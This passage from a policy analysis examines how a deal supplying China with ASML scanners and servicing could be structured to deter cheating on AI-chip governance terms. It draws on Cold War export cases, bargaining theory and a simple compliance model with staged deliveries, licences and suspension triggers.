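Export controls can't explain much of the 9.8 per cent fall in China's output of integrated circuits in 2022, which CSIS says came "following the imposition of export controls". The main controls only began in October of that year, during a worldwide slump in demand for chips.

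These cases weaken the case for an offer based on American servicing. YMTC lost that servicing in 2022 and survived, and Chinese etch and deposition tools have improved since. If American engineers returned to China's fabs in 2027 and left again in 2029, the second departure would probably hurt less than the first. Other fabs also learn from each withdrawal to keep more spare parts.

The Jinhua and YMTC cases provide much less evidence about scanners, because the two companies lost American tools and engineers while ASML continued to support its machines in China. The kind of memory YMTC makes also depends more on etching than on very fine lithography.

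Existing restrictions on servicing provide one partial test. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* reports that ASML is allowed to provide basic maintenance in China but not upgrades that improve a scanner's performance beyond narrow limits. ASML's former chief executive, Peter Wennink, has said that the company also can't use American spare parts that fall under export control. SMIC expanded despite these restrictions. According to American Affairs, one of its two advanced Shanghai fabs probably reached its full capacity of 35,000 wafers a month in 2025.

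Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of domestic immersion DUV lithography machines* reports that some fabs have spent two years using upgrades from secondary suppliers to get more out of their scanners. It also reports that the new Chinese scanners still use some critical parts from Japan, so Aishengna could keep building them if a cut-off did not include Japan.

### Two Cold War sales

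Governments have argued before about what a rival gains from a machine it can keep. In 1961 the US government blocked the Bryant Chucking Grinder Company of Vermont from selling the Soviet Union machines for grinding the parts of very small ball bearings, after a Senate subcommittee held hearings on the use of such bearings in missile guidance. In 1972 the Nixon administration allowed a larger sale of 164 machines. Supporters of that sale said the Soviet Union could buy similar machines from other Western countries.

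The grinders let the Soviet Union mass-produce precise miniature bearings. Critics blamed the sale for the greater accuracy of Soviet missiles such as the SS-18, but Donald MacKenzie doubts this in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of missile guidance. The dates are inconclusive. The first version of the SS-18 was in flight tests by 1973, which is very early for the new bearings to have made a difference, but more accurate versions followed later in the decade.

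In the other case, Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, shipped four very large milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad in 1982 and 1983. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computers that controlled them. The machines could shape ship propellers by moving the cutting tool along nine axes at once, and the allies' export rules forbade selling them to the Soviet Union. Wende Wrubel's law review article *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (1989) describes how the companies obtained licences by presenting the equipment as simpler models. The allies learned of the sales only in 1985, when a former employee of the trading firm involved told them.

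American officials said the machines had helped the Soviet navy make its propellers quieter and its submarines harder to track. The machines certainly gave the shipyard a better way to make complicated propellers, but it is less clear how much quieter they made the submarines, because the Victor III class, which entered service in the late 1970s, was already much quieter than its predecessors. John Walker, an American naval officer, was also selling Moscow secrets that revealed how well the US navy could hear Soviet submarines, which gave Soviet designers a reason to reduce noise in every way they could.

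Moscow's retained share was close to 100 per cent in both cases, because neither sale depended on a promise Moscow could break and the machines kept working after installation. A scanner should lose its usefulness faster, because it has to position thousands of wafers a day to within a few nanometres. A shipyard makes only a few propellers and can make up for a machine's wear by measuring and recutting the metal.

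More than a decade of argument, with intelligence agencies watching closely, did not establish how much a few imported machines had improved Soviet missiles or submarines. If China broke the deal, the suppliers would be similarly unsure how much of its later progress came from their tools, and could easily blame the deal for chips that China would have made anyway.

### Bargaining over things that change later bargains

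James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives a general explanation for why such deals are hard to make, and uses the Soviet demands on Finland in 1939 as an example. Stalin wanted some islands and a strip of land near Leningrad, and offered other territory in return. The land was worth much less to Finland than avoiding a war. But it would have put the Soviet Union in a better position to demand more, and Stalin could not believably promise to stop there, so Finland refused. The Soviet Union then invaded.

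Like the islands, chipmaking tools would strengthen the side that receives them in later negotiations. If China had more scanners, better-trained engineers and a working scanner industry of its own, it would need less from the suppliers and could ask for looser checks or leave the agreement with less to lose. Beijing may sincerely intend to comply when it signs, but the suppliers have to consider what it will want once it is stronger.

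Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows when a shift in bargaining power stops an agreement that would benefit both sides. In a simplified example, the suppliers and China have a total value of 100 to divide. Without a deal, the suppliers can secure 60 by relying on their controls, China can secure 30, and the dispute wastes the other 10. If the tools later let China secure 45 on its own, it will eventually insist on at least that much. That leaves the suppliers at most 55, less than the 60 they can secure without a deal, so they refuse.

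If the tools raise China's figure only to 35, a shift of 5, the suppliers can expect up to 65 and an agreement is possible. The deal fails when the shift in power is larger than the waste the deal would avoid, which is 10 here, so a shift of 15 rules it out. Powell finds the same pattern in preventive wars and surprise attacks, where large and rapid shifts in power also make peaceful bargains hard to sustain.

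Fearon had examined the speed of the shift in an earlier paper, *Bargaining over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996). He found that two sides could avoid war if they could divide what they were bargaining over finely enough, because each concession would then change the balance too little to be worth fighting over. The stronger side could still gain a lot through a series of these concessions. A government that sold China two scanners a year because it thought two never matter would run the same risk.

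The models are about territory and war, whereas a failed negotiation over chip tools would only leave the present controls in place. Those controls are becoming less effective as Chinese toolmakers improve, so the relevant shift is only what the deal adds to the progress Aishengna and Naura would have made without it. After a breach, the suppliers would also keep what they had learned about the locations of China's declared fabs and accelerators, though this information would go out of date.

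If the engineer is right that ASML's sales keep Chinese rivals out, each scanner would make China more dependent on foreign suppliers and weaken its position in the next negotiation, reversing the usual shift. Evidence from etch and deposition tools suggests this effect exists, but SMIC's advanced fabs are already testing Chinese scanners and the government wants them to continue. Scanners sold to those fabs would probably still strengthen China's position overall, and newer models would do so more than the 1980i.

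Routine servicing by ASML would give China the least lasting advantage, because Chinese fabs already receive it and need it again within months. The main danger is that China could build up a large stock of spare parts, which it would keep even if the suppliers stopped servicing the tools.

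## Staging delivery so that supply can be withdrawn

China will keep the terms only while it gains more from keeping them than from breaking them. That depends on how much it would lose if supply stopped and how soon, so the form and order of delivery matter as much as the amount.

### When compliance pays

Let b be China's yearly benefit from supply and c its yearly cost of keeping the terms. L is the number of years before the suppliers detect a breach and stop supply, and ρ is the retained share. The discount factor δ is how much China values a benefit next year relative to the same benefit now.

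Suppose Beijing is deciding whether to break the deal this year or wait until next year. Waiting costs it c, because it keeps the terms for one more year. In return, supply also lasts one year longer. In that extra year, which is L years away, China gets the full benefit b instead of the retained part ρb. Waiting therefore pays if

c ≤ δ^L × (1 − ρ) × b

If the values never change, the answer is the same every year, so China either complies indefinitely or cheats from the start.

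With b = 10, δ = 0.9 and L = 2, the limit on c is 0.81 × 0.4 × 10 = 3.24 if China would keep 60 per cent of the benefit, and 6.48 if it would keep 20 per cent.

China would gain from signing any agreement that cost it less than 10 a year. But with a retained share of 60 per cent, it would gain more by breaking than by keeping any agreement that cost over 3.24. If the terms cost 5, China would have good reason to sign and then cheat, so its willingness to sign is weak evidence that it will comply.

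Faster detection raises the limit less than a small cut in the retained share does. Cutting L from two years to six months raises the limit from 3.24 to 3.79, while cutting the retained share from 60 to 50 per cent raises it from 3.24 to 4.05.

The benefit will also shrink as Chinese tools improve. The relevant value of b is its value L years ahead, when supply would stop. Purely for illustration, the table assumes that b falls by 15 per cent a year.

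| Year | Benefit that year | Limit on c if China keeps 20% | Limit on c if China keeps 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 4.68 | 2.34 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 3.98 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 3.38 | 1.69 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 2.88 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 2.44 | 1.22 |

If the terms imposed a burden of 3 a year on China, it would cheat from the start with the higher retained share. With the lower share, it would comply for three years and start cheating in the fourth, even though supply would still be worth twice that burden. This is a problem because the most demanding governance features would arrive last, when China had least reason to accept them. The suppliers would need to ask for less over time or offer something new.

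The model leaves out several factors that could help the deal hold. Breaking it might bring tariffs or damage China's other negotiations, and the cost of compliance could fall once Huawei had redesigned its chips. The model also leaves out some risks. Detection isn't certain, so Beijing might bet on never being caught. The retained share is likely to be high just after a cut-off and fall later, which makes cheating more attractive to a government focused on the short term. Huawei or SMIC might also cheat without Beijing's approval.

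### Comparison with Aarne and Petrie's model

Aarne and Petrie analyse a different temptation. In their model, two blocs have agreed to limit AI development, and one may cheat to win a race for dominance. They set the value of cooperating at 1. Cooperation is then stable if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1

Suppose the value of winning the race (U(W)) is 1.5 and the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides (P(doom)) is 10 per cent. A bloc should then cheat only if the first side to cheat has at least a 74 per cent chance of going on to win (P(W | D)). Aarne and Petrie think checks on chips could detect cheating quickly enough to make such good odds unlikely.

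Supplying chipmaking tools would change this calculation by making cooperation worth more to China. If it raised that value from 1 to 1.1, China would need an 81 per cent chance of winning before cheating made sense. But the machines China kept would also improve its chances in a race. If they raised those chances from 70 to 85 per cent, the agreement would be less stable than it was without the tools. If supply can be stopped, cooperation is still worth more to China, but the tools improve its chances in a race by less.

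The result depends heavily on the value of winning. If that value is 2 instead of 1.5, the threshold falls from 74 to 56 per cent. Aarne and Petrie also assume that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe, and acknowledge that this makes cheating look less tempting than it is.

### Who moves first, and in what steps

Each side would like the other to go first. If the suppliers deliver before China acts, China can take the tools and then delay its side of the deal. The obvious remedy is for China to begin by registering its advanced fabs, foreign scanners and new accelerators. Washington would then license the first American service visits.

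Beijing would object that if the deal collapsed a month after China handed over a list of its advanced fabs, Washington could still use the list to draft new sanctions. A neutral body could hold the list until the first visits had taken place.

Iran agreed to act first in its 2015 nuclear agreement. It removed most of its centrifuges and sent most of its enriched uranium abroad. The other parties lifted sanctions in January 2016, after inspectors confirmed that the work was complete.

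Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would start with unique chip identities and a registry, then track each chip's custody with random audits, and only then add hardware features. The suppliers could release some of the tools or servicing at each step.

Delivering two scanners a year instead of ten at once would limit what China could gain by cheating. If it cheated from the start and inspectors took two years to find out, it would have four scanners instead of ten. Chinese fabs would object that they plan a production line as a whole, and that the suppliers could make new demands before each delivery. China would also have less to lose by cheating as fewer scanners remained to be delivered, and after the last one arrived, it would risk losing only servicing.

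The United States agreed to staged deliveries in a 1994 deal with North Korea. The North froze its plutonium programme in return for 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and two power reactors, whose key nuclear parts would arrive only after inspectors had accounted for its past activities. In 2002 Washington accused the North of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil shipments stopped. Within weeks the North expelled the inspectors, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. It never got the reactors, so staging the deliveries limited what it gained from the deal but didn't stop it from leaving.

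**Servicing before new machines.** Servicing should come first because a fab needs it again within months, while a scanner stays useful for years. The trial period before any new scanner arrives should be longer than L. If inspectors need two years to detect a breach, one year without a detected breach is weak evidence that China is complying.

China would complain that the least valuable part of the offer came first, and that ASML and Tokyo Electron already provide most of it. Current controls already allow basic maintenance but not major upgrades, though China has no way to earn the upgrades.

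### Limiting stocks of parts

A two-year stockpile of spare parts would have the same effect as adding two years to the detection time. In the example with a retained share of 20 per cent, it would lower the limit on c from 6.48 to 5.25. The suppliers could prevent such a stockpile by sending a new part only when the worn one came back, and by capping each fab's stock at about three months' use.

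A Chinese fab would dislike having only a small stock of spare parts, because it loses revenue whenever a scanner is idle for lack of a part. Beijing would dislike it more, since the small stock is meant to leave China exposed if supply is withdrawn. A larger reserve in a third country such as Singapore would reduce delays without putting the parts under Chinese control.

The Netherlands already appears to license spare parts for limited periods. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)* (2024), a member of the Dutch lower house asked whether the government planned to stop renewing export licences for parts for ASML machines already sold to Chinese companies. But parts can get past export controls. Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Van der Burg en Kamminga* (2024) cites a report that at least 170 parts for ASML machines had reached Russia since the war in Ukraine began. Small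 parts for old machines are easier to smuggle than a laser or a lens, so limits on the largest parts would be the hardest to evade.

### Leases instead of sales

If ASML leased its scanners, it would still own them. The lease could forbid a fab from moving a machine, taking it apart or letting a Chinese toolmaker study it, and ASML could demand the machine back after a breach.

Chipmaking tools would be hard to recover once delivered. In 2022, sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine forced Western leasing companies to end their contracts with Russian airlines. Moscow allowed the airlines to keep flying the planes, and the companies lost control of about 400 aircraft. A plane can at least be seized when it lands abroad, whereas an immersion scanner inside a Shanghai fab would stay there unless the Chinese authorities let ASML remove it.

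A lease could even make cheating cheaper. Suppose a fab pays $7 million a year for a $70 million scanner. If China breaks the deal after three years, the fab keeps the scanner and stops paying, having spent only $21 million. To prevent this, ASML would need a deposit close to the full price, held outside China.

Deposits help less than they seem to. Forfeiting a deposit worth a full year's benefit would raise the limit on c only from 3.24 to 4.05, because another year of compliance would only postpone China's loss of the deposit. Chinese fabs would also resent paying full price for a machine they did not own. Chipmakers sometimes lease equipment for financial reasons, but no government appears to have used a lease to enforce limits on AI chips. Leasing would add modestly to limits on servicing and parts but would be a poor substitute for them.

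### Remote disabling

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could shut down its EUV scanners remotely. According to TechCentral's version of the story, ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could do this if China invaded Taiwan, where TSMC has more of these machines than any other chipmaker. The Dutch government had also simulated an invasion. *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*, in the South China Morning Post, is the same story, so it doesn't independently confirm the claim.

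The report relied on anonymous sources, and ASML declined to comment. It covered only EUV scanners, which China cannot buy. There is no comparable report about immersion scanners, and no public case of ASML using a remote shutdown against a customer. The sources also said that EUV scanners soon stop working without ASML's spare parts, so withholding parts may have much the same effect as a remote shutdown, but more slowly.

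If ASML could build such a switch into new immersion scanners, the switch would reduce the retained share more than any other measure on this list. It would not affect the roughly 350 scanners China already has unless ASML could add it through software. A fab could also disconnect a scanner from the network before cheating. To counter that, ASML could design the scanner to stop, or lose some accuracy, unless it received a new authorisation every few months.

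Aarne and Petrie describe a similar system for AI chips. Each version of a chip's firmware would expire after a set period, perhaps a month at first, and the chip would lock unless its owner had installed a new version. In one variant, the chip would fall back to a restricted set of permitted uses. A scanner could likewise fall back to the accuracy needed for 28-nanometre chips, so factories making chips for cars could keep using it. It is unknown whether Chinese engineers, who would have physical access to the scanner, could defeat such a lock.

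Beijing would almost certainly refuse tools that could be disabled remotely. It has reportedly held up purchases of Nvidia's chips over possible security risks, and an off switch in a fab would worry it far more. ASML might be reluctant too, since customers in other countries would wonder whether their own machines had one. The suppliers should not make the offer depend on remote disabling.

### Short licences and the South Korean fabs

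When licences last only a year, supply stops unless the government renews them. The United States already issues annual licences for memory fabs in China owned by the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

These fabs could once import most American tools without individual licences, under a programme called Validated End-User. *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (Nam, 2026) describes the permission that SK Hynix received in 2023 as effectively indefinite. In August 2025 the US Commerce Department announced that it would end the arrangement and gave the companies 120 days to apply for licences. It promised to approve what they needed to run their existing fabs but nothing to expand or upgrade them (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs*, 2025). The formal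 rule, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), took effect on 31 December.

Washington then approved a year's supply for both companies, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. The licences limit quantity as well as duration. In early November 2026, SK Hynix was still negotiating its licence for 2027.

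SK Hynix also wants to install equipment in an empty cleanroom at its plant in Dalian. It says this would only fill an existing building, but American officials have treated it as a possible expansion and have neither approved nor formally refused it. AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) reports that executives from Solidigm, the company's American subsidiary, have met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times since late August. Solidigm is considering a $45 billion investment in New York, and SK Hynix argues that more production in Dalian would help pay for it.

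This shows that annual licences can work, but also why China would object to them. A renewal can easily turn into a negotiation about something else, and Beijing will expect worse treatment than Washington gives an ally's company. The cleanroom dispute also shows that a promise to allow "operation" but not "expansion" needs a precise definition, such as a maximum number of wafers a month.

A licence that is too short could also raise the retained share, by encouraging stockpiling, and reduce b, by helping Chinese toolmakers. Samsung and SK Hynix are spending more on equipment for their Chinese fabs through 2027 while access becomes less predictable, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026). They may be buying while they can. The Thai news outlet bangkokbiznews (2026) reports that both companies are also testing Chinese tools, which cost 20 to 30 per cent less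 than Western ones, in case Washington tightens its rules on sales and servicing. Chinese fabs would have even more reason to test them.

A reasonable compromise would be a one-year licence that the government had to renew unless inspectors had reported a breach. The government would have to decide six months before the current licence expired. Fabs could then plan ahead, and the suppliers would still control each year's parts.

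### Agreed triggers for suspension

The agreement should specify which breaches would stop which supplies. Otherwise the three governments might argue for months about how to respond, and China could not tell whether a suspension was a penalty or a change of policy. Aarne and Petrie's model includes only one kind of cheating, which ends the agreement, but they recognise that real cases would range from refusing one inspection to running a secret data centre. They think an agreement's survival may depend on how well governments handle the cases in between.

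The periods in this table are illustrative.

| Finding | What would stop | When |
|---|---|---|
| China's register or machine records are late | Deliveries of new machines | After 30 days |
| Accelerators are missing and China has not explained why | Deliveries of new machines and American servicing | After 60 days |
| A fab has made accelerators without the agreed features, or China has barred inspectors | All supply under the agreement | Within a week |

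China would want a say in whether a breach had occurred, but giving it a veto would make the triggers useless. The Iran nuclear agreement avoided this problem by making UN sanctions return automatically unless the Security Council voted within 30 days of a complaint to keep them lifted. A veto therefore couldn't stop their return. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. China rejected the move as legally flawed, so it would probably resist a similar clause aimed at itself.

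China might accept a panel that included Chinese experts and ruled only on facts, such as whether a chip lacked the required governance features. Each supplying government would then decide about its own licences. China should also be able to regain supply after a violation. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a country caught cheating could rebuild trust by accepting more intrusive inspections for a time. For example, American engineers could return after China had passed six months of extra fab visits.

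### What if Washington stops first?

Beijing has to consider the opposite danger, that it could redesign its accelerators, open its fabs and still lose supply. The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018 while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

American chip policy has changed abruptly too. The South Korean fabs lost an indefinite permission within about two years of receiving it. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended trade restrictions to any company at least half owned by companies already on the lists, as announced in *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025). Washington later suspended the rule for a year, according to PolicyRisk's *US Revokes Export Green Lights for Key Chinese Chip Giants*. Beijing would welcome the suspension, but its one-year limit shows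 how temporary such a concession can be.

The allies cannot fully guarantee their own promises either. Before the Dutch restrictions on newer immersion scanners took effect, American officials asked ASML to cancel some shipments already scheduled for China, according to TechCentral. Dutch opposition to the MATCH Act may reassure Beijing about the Dutch government's intentions, but less about its ability to keep ASML's engineers working in China if the United States objected.

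The test shows that reliability matters to the suppliers as well, because an unreliable supplier gives China a reason to cheat early, before supply ends. Suppose China sees a 20 per cent chance each year that supply will end whatever China does. A benefit two years away is then worth (0.9 × 0.8)², or 52 per cent, of its full value instead of 81 per cent. The limit on c falls from 6.48 to 4.15 with the lower retained share, and from 3.24 to 2.07 with the higher one.

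A related problem in Aarne and Petrie's model is that the side that is ahead has more reason to leave an agreement, because it is more likely to win a race. The United States is currently ahead.

Several safeguards could reduce the risk:

- China's duties would lapse if supply stopped without a finding of breach. It could close its fabs to inspectors and turn off location checks, though it could not erase what the inspectors had already learned.
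- The suppliers would give a year's notice before ending supply for any reason other than a breach, and keep filling orders for parts during that time.
- The reserve of parts in a third country would go to China if a supplier left without cause. Its size would need care, because Beijing might try to provoke a supplier into leaving.
- No accelerator would stop working because a foreign government had failed to sign something. In one of Aarne and Petrie's designs, a single party's signature is enough to keep existing firmware valid, so no other party can shut the chips down.
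- Congress would approve the agreement at the start. One of the bills attached to the defence legislation would give Congress 30 days to block some licences for advanced AI chips, Faisal reports. A single review of the whole agreement would be better for China than a review of every licence.

ASML would also need protection from claims for breach of contract if a government banned it from servicing Chinese fabs. In 2026 a member of the Dutch parliament asked the government how likely such claims were. ASML's contracts with Chinese fabs should therefore allow suspension when the agreement's triggers are met. The contracts could require compensation for suspensions for any other reason, which would make those suspensions more expensive for the supplying governments.

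None of this would bind a determined president or a hostile Congress. China's best protection is probably that it can retaliate, above all by restricting rare earths again. The agreement could reflect this by setting the same renewal date for China's mineral licences and the suppliers' servicing licences.

### Promising new access or threatening present servicing

The suppliers could offer China something new, or threaten to take away the servicing it has now. In the earlier example, a fab can make 100 units of advanced chips a year under present conditions, 120 with new tools and American servicing, and 80 if all foreign servicing ends. Gaining the new tools and American servicing is therefore worth 20 units a year to China, and so is keeping the servicing it has now.

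The threat looks better to a government worried about Chinese AI because it would not give China any extra chipmaking capacity. It would also be quicker to try, since there would be nothing to build or deliver. But the suppliers would have to carry out the threat if China defied it, whereas they would lose very little if China turned down an offer. ASML would then lose business, and the suppliers would find out whether a cut-off creates a Chinese rival. The Dutch government might not take part.

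A threat also works only if China believes that complying will end it. According to 葉, Senator Pete Ricketts, who is leading the push for the MATCH Act, says that keeping advanced chipmaking equipment out of China is necessary to stop the country from building its own chip industry. If that is the purpose, Beijing has no reason to think that putting location checks on Ascend chips would restore servicing, and it would do better to spend the money on Chinese scanners.

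The two approaches could work together if the threat applied only after a breach. China would get American servicing when it signed, and ASML's existing work would continue. If China then made accelerators in secret, it would lose both. In the example, its output would fall to 80, a retained share of minus 100 per cent, and the limit on c would rise to 0.81 × 2 × 10, or 16.2. This is more than the whole yearly benefit of 10, so China would do better to comply with any deal that was worth signing.

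Beijing would worry that a false accusation, or a president looking for an excuse, could leave it much worse off than if it had never signed. The suppliers should therefore not withdraw ASML's present servicing over minor breaches, and should end it only if the panel found that a fab had deliberately made accelerators without the features. They would also have to agree among themselves that they were willing to end it, because they should not count on a penalty that the Dutch government would never apply.
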